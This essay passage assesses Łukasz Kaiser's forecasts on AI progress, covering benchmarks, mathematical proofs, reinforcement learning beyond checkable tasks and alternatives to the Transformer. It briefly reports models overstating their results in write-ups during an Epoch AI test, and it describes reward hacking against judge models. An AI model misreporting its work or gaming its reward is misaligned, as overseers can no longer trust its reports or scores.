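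This is a very sharp improvement, and it happened in the period Kaiser named. The models of 2025 failed nearly every project, but the 2.5% result doesn't refute his estimate, because he was speaking of tasks, and a project contains many of them. Suppose a project consists of 20 tasks and a single failure spoils the result. A model that gets each task right 83% of the time completes only 0.83²⁰, or about 2.4%, of such projects. At 96% per task, it completes about 44%. So a model could have done most computer tasks in 2025 while being nearly useless for whole projects. This calculation is simplified, since agents can notice and repair some of their mistakes, and it doesn't prove that Kaiser's estimate was right.

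The index is also a limited test of his forecast because it leaves out work that requires talking to a client or cooperating with a team, which is a large part of many jobs. It has no physical tasks either, so it can't show that AI will take over computer work before physical work. Kaiser's ride to the metro is a partial counterexample, because driverless cars were carrying paying passengers in San Francisco before AI agents could complete more than a few freelance projects.

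Kaiser also separates tasks from jobs, and doesn't expect AI to replace whole jobs immediately. Labenz explains that the effect of automating tasks on employment depends on demand. People mostly buy only as much accounting as they have to, so if AI makes accountants twice as productive, their clients may need half as many of them. Demand for software could grow much more, and if it doubles along with programmers' productivity, employment stays the same. Labenz expects the effects on employment to be undeniable by 2027 or 2028. Kaiser gives no date or number for jobs.

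### Mathematics and science

In his talk, Kaiser hoped for an AI scientist that would help cure cancer, develop new materials and get people to Mars. In October 2025 he could point to a much smaller achievement. A colleague had given a reasoning model a mathematics paper and asked whether it could improve the result, and the model proved a better bound after 17 minutes.

The details match a case that Sébastien Bubeck, then at OpenAI, had described that August. *Are Convex Optimization Curves Convex?* (Barzilai, Shamir and Zamani, 2025) asks whether each step of gradient descent, a method that finds the lowest point of a function by repeatedly stepping downhill, always lowers the function by no more than the step before. The answer depends on the step size and on L, a number that limits how quickly the function's slope can change. The first version proved that the answer is yes for step sizes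 up to 1/L and showed that it can be no above 1.75/L. The model extended the proof to 1.5/L.

It was a new proof of a real result, but the mathematicians had already closed the whole gap in a revised version of the paper, by proving the claim up to 1.75/L. Kaiser didn't mention this, but he presented the example as one of the "little things" that models could improve, and said he wanted them to improve big things.

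A year later they had done so in mathematics. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which dates from 1991. A wave may concentrate strongly at one instant, and the conjecture limits how strongly it can concentrate on average over a stretch of time. OpenAI published the proof that month in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. The proof also settles two other central problems in every dimension, Stein's restriction conjecture and the Kakeya conjecture, which asks how little room one needs to turn a needle around. People had solved the Kakeya problem in three dimensions only in 2025.

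The same proof is relevant to Kaiser's forecast about Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a mathematical argument. Asked about Lean at his talk, he said that ChatGPT could probably install and run it, but had been trained on little Lean and was unlikely to be good at it. He hoped this would change within a few months. In October 2026 OpenAI had a Lean version of the local smoothing proof one day after the proof itself. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof had already written Lean proofs of competition problems in 2024, so this was a smaller advance than it may seem. OpenAI's result also doesn't show whether ordinary ChatGPT users had good Lean support by early 2026, which is closer to what Kaiser hoped for.

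One famous proof is also not enough to judge how often the models succeed. OpenAI's October release had results on only about 9% of the open problems the company had tried. More importantly for Kaiser's larger hopes, mathematics is the science best suited to his method. A program can check a proof in minutes, but researchers may need years of trials to find out whether a cancer treatment works. Kaiser himself says that scientists often rely on intuition and loose metaphors to decide what to work on, and that models have not learned to do this as well as they handle technical steps.

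### AI research

By June 2026 Kaiser was using Codex every day and had seen a tenfold productivity gain in his own research, according to the episode notes from Unsupervised Learning. If AI instantly does a share s of a person's work, the person becomes at most 1/(1 − s) times as fast. Handing over half the work doubles the speed, and a tenfold gain requires handing over at least 90%. This is possible for someone who spends most of the day writing code and running experiments. Kaiser may instead have meant that he could run ten times as many experiments, which need not produce ten times as many discoveries.

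People are often bad at estimating such gains. In a 2025 trial by the research organisation METR, 16 experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, when it had made them 19% slower. The tools have improved greatly since, so the slowdown is out of date, but the trial is still a reason not to treat anyone's impression as a measurement.

OpenAI's internal figures are more systematic. According to Constantin, the company reported in September 2026 that its research organisation used 3.1 days of work by AI agents for each day of human work. The figure measures how long the agents worked, not how useful their work was. If an agent's day were worth as much as a person's, the total would be 4.1 times what the people could do alone, but an agent's day might be worth much more or much less.

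In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, tested whether models could do the inventive part of the job. It asked them to devise a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better but still didn't fully solve the task, and they already knew about the human method, so their results are weaker evidence of an ability to invent.

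Epoch AI's result is consistent with Kaiser's tenfold gain, because he chooses the question, judges the results and decides what to try next, while the test left those decisions to the model. A researcher with good ideas can gain a great deal from a model that produces few good ones. But the test suggests that a laboratory without researchers like him wouldn't see the same gain. It covers only one research problem, and the best models of December 2026 may do better on others.

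### Safety, speed and public statements

In its summary of the October talk, OpenAI claims that Kaiser's framing "emphasized safety" and that he wanted progress to be "accessible to all". The transcript doesn't support the first claim. Kaiser makes no argument about AI risk and mentions safety only when he says that self-driving cars have to be safe and that human drivers are reasonably safe too. The second claim has a little more support, since he says that university researchers can work on reasoning models without paying for pretraining by starting from models that companies have already released.

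He came closer to the subject with Hernandez, calling the sharp improvement he expected "something to almost be a little scared of". The chapter list in *The Brain Behind OpenAI & Google* (2025) shows that they also discussed whether AI is moving too fast, using an analogy with cars, and whether it will bring abundance or leave people with everyday problems. The list gives only the topics, not Kaiser's views on them. According to IQ.wiki, he mentioned research on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), reliability and human oversight in his conversation with Turck.

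In November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive and most of the staff threatened to leave, Kaiser posted "OpenAI is nothing without its people", according to IQ.wiki. Many of his colleagues posted the same sentence, which expressed support for the staff and was not about AI safety.

Pachocki has been far more explicit. In *An Alien Mind*, he wrote that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. Alignment means getting an AI to pursue the goals its developers intend. He hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until companies share safety standards, and in July 2026 he signed an open letter asking the US government to pace AI development, as Constantin reports. If companies follow his advice, safety could limit progress before GPUs and energy do. Kaiser had probably left OpenAI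 by the time the essay appeared, and his remark about being a little scared doesn't show whether he would support a slowdown.

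## Whether Transformers that reason are enough

Reasoning models learn from tasks whose answers a program can check, but most of what people do can't be checked that way. Kaiser gives the example of ChatGPT in a bar. It would have to remember what an old friend likes to talk about, consider what someone it met an hour ago has said, and tell a joke that suits the company that evening and is "actually really funny". A record of the evening would not include a correct answer to compare the joke with.

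Kaiser wants RL to work on any text, as pretraining does. The boundary between pretraining and RL would then become what he calls a slider. RL could start earlier, from a weaker pretrained model that would catch up on its own.

He discussed RL beyond verifiable tasks again in June 2026 with Jacob Effron, the host of Unsupervised Learning. According to the episode notes, he believed deeply in how far the current approach has come but doubted whether Transformers can generalize, or do well on tasks that differ from those in training, the way people do.

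### Reinforcement learning without a checker

One substitute for a checker is an answer that a person has already written. This is the idea behind JEPO, a method from the 2025 paper *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*. The model reads a question x and writes a chain of thought c. The reward depends on how probable the model then finds the written answer a. The method rests on an inequality:

log p(a | x) ≥ average over chains of log p(a | x, c)

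The goal is to raise the left side, the probability of the written answer across all the chains the model might write. The right side is easier to estimate and never exceeds the left, so raising it raises a lower bound on the left. Suppose the model writes two chains equally often, and the written answer has a probability of 50% after one and 2% after the other. The overall probability is 26%, whose logarithm is −1.35, while the average of the two logarithms is −2.30. Training makes the first chain more common and the answer more probable after either chain.

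On mathematics problems with short answers, JEPO did about as well as RL with a checker. On long proofs that no program could check, it beat ordinary training on the same proofs. But that test measured how much probability the model assigned to human proofs, not whether it could write correct ones. JEPO wouldn't help much with jokes in the bar either, because a new joke would earn little reward if it differed from the written one, however funny it was.

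Ali Hatamizadeh and colleagues at Nvidia extended a similar idea to arbitrary text in 2025. Their model writes a chain of thought before it predicts the next token, and is rewarded according to how much the chain improves the prediction. This training raised a 12-billion-parameter model's average score on a set of mathematics and science tests from 43% to 61%. In January 2026 Ximing Lu and colleagues, also at Nvidia, removed key steps from passages of web text and had models choose the missing step from several candidates. Models that had stopped improving on existing RL problems began to improve again. These experiments come close to what Kaiser asked for, but they used fairly small models and mostly measured skills that a program can already check.

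The other common substitute is a second language model that acts as a judge. In the 2026 talk *Reinforcement Learning without Verifiable Rewards*, Brown discusses judges that work from a rubric, a list of specific requirements. A rubric for a legal memo might require it to cite the right statute and warn the client about a deadline. The danger is reward hacking, in which the model learns to satisfy the judge without doing the job well. Kaiser's team saw a mild form of this in 2021, when searching through too many solutions turned up wrong ones that their verifier rated highly.

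Better judges can reduce the problem. For DeepSeekMath-V2, released in November 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained one model to grade proofs and another to write them, and added a check on whether the faults the grader reported were real. The system scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam exam, a very hard mathematics contest for undergraduates. But a proof is either right or wrong, even when no program can check it, while people can disagree about whether a joke is funny without any of them being wrong.

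Yann Dubois, who co-leads an OpenAI team that does the last stages of training, thinks the company has already moved beyond checkable tasks. He explained why in an interview soon after GPT-5.5's release in 2026, published as The Transcript Desk's *Why AI Progress Suddenly Feels Real*. He said OpenAI had trained its early reasoning models mainly on problems with known answers, then applied the same algorithms to messy real-world work. He sees nothing "deeply special about coding or math". Those fields improved first because the people who build the models write code themselves and because results there are easy to test.

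GDPval, an OpenAI test, supports him to some extent. Experts compare a model's work with a professional's on tasks such as writing a sales presentation or a care plan, without knowing which is which. GPT-5 matched or beat the professional on about 39% of tasks in the summer of 2025, and GPT-5.2 did so on about 71% that December. The scores can't show how much of the gain came from RL. The tasks also come with full instructions, but Dubois himself says much of the difficulty of real work is finding out what the task requires.

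Jakub Pachocki gives a more theoretical reason for optimism in The Transcript Desk's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code*. A mathematics problem that takes a year has a clear test of success at the end, but it is unclear what to do on the first day. Models that work on long problems therefore have to learn to judge partial progress, and they need the same skill in fields without checkable answers. He reported "very encouraging signs" from RL in such fields, but gave no figures.

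### Whether the skills carry over

Jerry Tworek, who had overall charge of the o1 research, is much less optimistic. He left OpenAI in January 2026 and explained his reasons in an interview that month. According to Stellar Moments' summary, *Jerry Tworek on Why Static Models Will Never Be AGI* (2026), he thinks that RL can make a model good at almost any skill with a usable reward, but that models probably don't do very well outside what they trained on. When they get stuck, they become "hopeless pretty quickly", because they can't change their weights in response to failure. He now thinks AGI requires continual learning, in which a model keeps learning after its release.

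Tworek also worries about slow rewards. A founder may wait five or ten years to find out whether an early decision was good, and even then the outcome may have been luck. A better judge can't remove that delay.

Sutskever made a similar point about generalization in November 2025. He compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does well. He expects the second to have the better career, and thinks today's models resemble the first.

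Richard Sutton, one of the founders of RL, raised a more basic objection in September 2025. He argued that large language models are a dead end because they learn to predict what a person would write rather than what will happen in the world, have no goals of their own, and do not learn from the consequences of their actions.

Kaiser's October talk contains a partial answer to Sutton, although he doesn't mention him there. RL rewards a reasoning model for what it achieves, and a model that uses tools can get information that no person wrote into its training text. Kaiser still starts from pretraining because a network with random weights would almost never produce a correct solution, so RL would have nothing to reward. He wants to start RL from weaker pretrained models, which is somewhat closer to Sutton's position. The Nvidia experiments on web text would satisfy Sutton less, because those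 models still learn from what people have written.

Pachocki replies that models already learn continually within their context, the text they can take in at one time. An agent whose program fails can read the error message and try something else. He sees RL as a way to make models better at this kind of learning, which needs even less data than RL does. The long searches behind OpenAI's mathematical proofs suggest that models can recover from some failed attempts, so "hopeless" is too strong for mathematics. But models have trained heavily on mathematics, and Tworek's complaint is about unfamiliar problems.

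Dubois, Pachocki's colleague, doesn't think continual learning is solved. He says a model may be more useful than most new employees on its first day at a company, but then stays at about the same level while the employees learn. Suppose the model is worth 5 units a month, and a new employee starts at 2 and gains 1 each month. The employee overtakes the model after three months and has contributed more in total after six. In 2023 Dubois expected OpenAI to solve this within about six months.

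His account of OpenAI's progress also fits Tworek's better than it first seems. He says skills carry over between subjects when the underlying ability is the same, so a model that knows many programming languages needs little extra training in C++. But skill at contests doesn't teach a model to handle vague instructions. To improve its models in a new field, OpenAI has to collect suitable data and find people who understand the work. That approach may well cover much of the economy, but it doesn't produce the ability Kaiser cares about most, learning a new field from very little data.

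### Kaiser's attempts to improve the Transformer

Kaiser doubts that a new network architecture will solve these problems. He thinks more depends on how a model learns its chains of thought, including what earns a reward and which steps get credit. He reached this view after several years of trying to improve the Transformer's design.

In *Universal Transformers* (2018), Kaiser and his co-authors replaced the stack of different layers with one layer that the network applies repeatedly. Each token can stop after a different number of rounds, so hard tokens get more computation. The model was trained on sequences of up to 40 symbols and tested on sequences of 400. In addition, it got about 34% of the digits right, compared with 7% for an ordinary Transformer. The Neural GPU, whose training was more carefully staged, got every digit right. A chain of thought also gives a model extra steps when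 it needs them, without a new architecture.

In *Reformer* (2020), Kaiser, Nikita Kitaev and Anselm Levskaya aimed to make attention more efficient on long texts. With 65,536 tokens, full attention compares about 4.3 billion pairs, and one table of scores takes 16 gigabytes of memory. Most of the weight goes to a few keys that closely match the query, so most of these comparisons contribute little.

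Reformer looks for the likely matches by hashing, or grouping vectors into buckets by their direction. It multiplies each vector by a random matrix and chooses the bucket from the position and sign of the entry with the largest absolute value in the result. Similar vectors usually land in the same bucket. The network then sorts the tokens by bucket, cuts the list into chunks of, say, 64, and lets each token attend to its own chunk and the one before it, which takes 128 comparisons per token. Some good matches land in different buckets, so the network repeats the process with new random matrices. Eight rounds take 1,024 comparisons per token, still 64 times fewer than 65,536, though the sorting takes extra time.

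Reformer also saves memory during training. Networks normally store the output of every layer, because training needs those outputs to calculate the changes to the weights. Reformer carries two vectors per token and updates them in turn:

y₁ = x₁ + Attention(x₂)

y₂ = x₂ + FeedForward(y₁)

FeedForward is the small network that processes each token separately. These steps are reversible. Given y₁ and y₂, the program can compute x₂ = y₂ − FeedForward(y₁) and then x₁ = y₁ − Attention(x₂), so it doesn't have to store the outputs of earlier layers. This takes about a third more computation, because the program has to run each layer again.

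*Performer* (2020), by Krzysztof Choromanski, Kaiser and others, used a different approximation. It turns each query and key into a list of random features whose products approximate the usual attention weights before they are scaled to add up to 1. The network can then add up the contributions of all earlier tokens once and use the total for each new query. The work grows with n rather than n², but the total has a fixed size, so a long text again has to fit into a fixed state, which was the weakness of the RNN.

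Two papers from 2021 made Transformers more efficient in other ways. Hourglass merges neighbouring tokens in its middle layers. With groups of three, those layers have a third as many positions and a ninth as many pairs to compare. *Sparse is Enough in Scaling Transformers* describes a model that activates only a small part of each layer for each token. A 17-billion-parameter version wrote text about 20 times faster than an ordinary Transformer of that size, but only when it wrote one text at a time on a CPU. Companies usually serve many users at once on GPUs. The method also did not speed up training.

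Ordinary attention survived partly because engineers reduced the time and memory it needs without approximating it. In 2022 Tri Dao and colleagues introduced FlashAttention, which computes the exact result without storing the full table of scores. Attention also took a smaller share of the total computation than one might expect from its n² growth. If each token's vector has d entries, a typical layer does about 24d² operations per token outside the comparisons and 4nd to compare the token with n others. The comparisons take more operations than the rest only when n exceeds 6d, or about 25,000 tokens for d = 4,096, and models around 2020 usually handled a few thousand.

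Some of these ideas later returned in other forms. DeepSeek-V3.2 (2025) uses a small learned component to choose 2,048 earlier tokens for each query, which serves the same purpose as Reformer's hashing. Many large models activate only a few of their subnetworks, called experts, for each token, though this design comes from earlier work by Shazeer and others. Several recent models combine ordinary attention with fixed-state layers related to Performer's. However, the Chinese company MiniMax returned to full attention in 2025 after finding that its version that used less compute was weaker at multi-step reasoning.

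In March 2024 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, interviewed seven of the eight Transformer authors on stage, including Kaiser. During the interview, Gomez said that the world needed something better than the Transformer. A month later, Kaiser gave a talk in San Francisco subtitled "What Comes After GPT?". According to Pathway's *The Future of Large Language Models* (2024), his answer was mainly about finding and using better data.

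### The 2026 debate and the slope test

Pathway, the start-up that hosted that talk, also hosted a debate about Transformers in San Francisco in May 2026. Kaiser argued for them, while Llion Jones, Mathias Lechner and Pathway's chief scientist, Adrian Kosowski, argued for alternatives. If Kaiser is one of Pathway's backers, as Sacra reports, he has a financial interest in one of the alternatives he argued against. Pathway's page about the 2024 talk does not mention an investment.

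The case for Transformers is that reasoning has already removed one of their main theoretical limits, the fixed number of steps before an answer. Any replacement would still need a way to learn from tasks without checkable answers, and would have to catch up with years of work on chips and software built around Transformers.

Jones, who co-wrote the Transformer paper and co-founded the Japanese company Sakana AI, draws the opposite lesson from the field's history. Before 2017, researchers spent years on small improvements to RNNs, most of which the Transformer made irrelevant. He thinks the success of Transformers now discourages people from looking for the next such change. His team's Continuous Thought Machine (2025) gives each artificial neuron its own memory of recent signals and lets the network process an input over several internal steps. It learned to solve mazes and could handle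 larger ones than it had trained on, but this doesn't show that it would make a better language model.

Kosowski's alternative is BDH (Baby Dragon Hatchling), which Pathway published in 2025. It stores its working memory in the connections between artificial neurons. A connection grows stronger when the neurons it joins are active together, so the memory changes as the model reads. Kosowski and his colleagues hope this will let a model reason over very long periods and learn from experience, which Tworek finds missing. In their tests, BDH performed about as well as a Transformer modelled on GPT-2 and trained on the same amount of data, at sizes from 10 million to 1 billion parameters.

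Lechner, a co-founder of the American company Liquid AI, argues on more practical grounds that phones and cars have little memory and power, so a model that suits them need not look like one built for a data centre. In the company's LFM2 (2025), 10 of the 16 blocks use short convolutions and only 6 use attention. The model runs up to twice as fast on ordinary processors as Transformers of similar size. This is good evidence that many attention layers are unnecessary in small models, though Liquid AI kept some.

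Kaiser's test for a rival is whether it has a better slope on the scaling curve, a plot of how error falls as computing power grows. He would accept a design that starts out 50 times slower if its error then falls faster. Suppose the Transformer's error is C⁻ᵃ, where C is the amount of computing, and the rival's is (C/k)⁻ᵇ, where k is its initial handicap. If b is greater than a, the rival leads once

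C > k^(b/(b − a))

The table uses k = 50 and a = 0.05. All the numbers are illustrative and do not describe real models. C = 1 is the amount of computing at which the Transformer's error is 1.

| Rival's slope, b | Computing needed before the rival leads |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,500 |
| 0.08 | about 34,000 |
| 0.07 | about 880,000 |
| 0.06 | about 16 billion |

For comparison, the computing used to train the largest models grew by a factor of a few hundred thousand between GPT-2 in 2019 and the leading models of 2025. A rival with twice the Transformer's slope would have overtaken it early in that period, while one with a slope of 0.06 would still be far behind. Small differences in slope are also hard to measure, because ten times the computing reduces the Transformer's error in this example by 11% and the error of the rival with a slope of 0.06 by 13%. Real curves flatten towards a minimum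 error, which makes the slope harder to estimate.

In 2022, Yi Tay and colleagues at Google ran the kind of comparison Kaiser's test requires. They compared about ten designs, including Universal Transformers and Performer, both of which Kaiser helped invent. The ordinary Transformer scaled best overall, although other designs beat it at particular sizes.

BDH hasn't passed it either. It matches a Transformer over a range of sizes, which suggests a similar scaling slope, and a billion parameters is small by current standards. Tworek is looking for a steeper slope. His new company, Core Automation, wants to develop new learning algorithms and architectures that scale better than Transformers, according to The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek launches Core Automation*.

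OpenAI is also looking for an alternative to the Transformer. In June, The Information (2026) reported Shazeer's move to OpenAI. He is to lead its architecture research, according to 凤凰网's *Transformer之父离开谷歌，奥特曼等了他十年* (2026). Unlike most start-ups, OpenAI has enough computing power to measure how quickly a rival architecture improves with scale at the sizes where it would matter.
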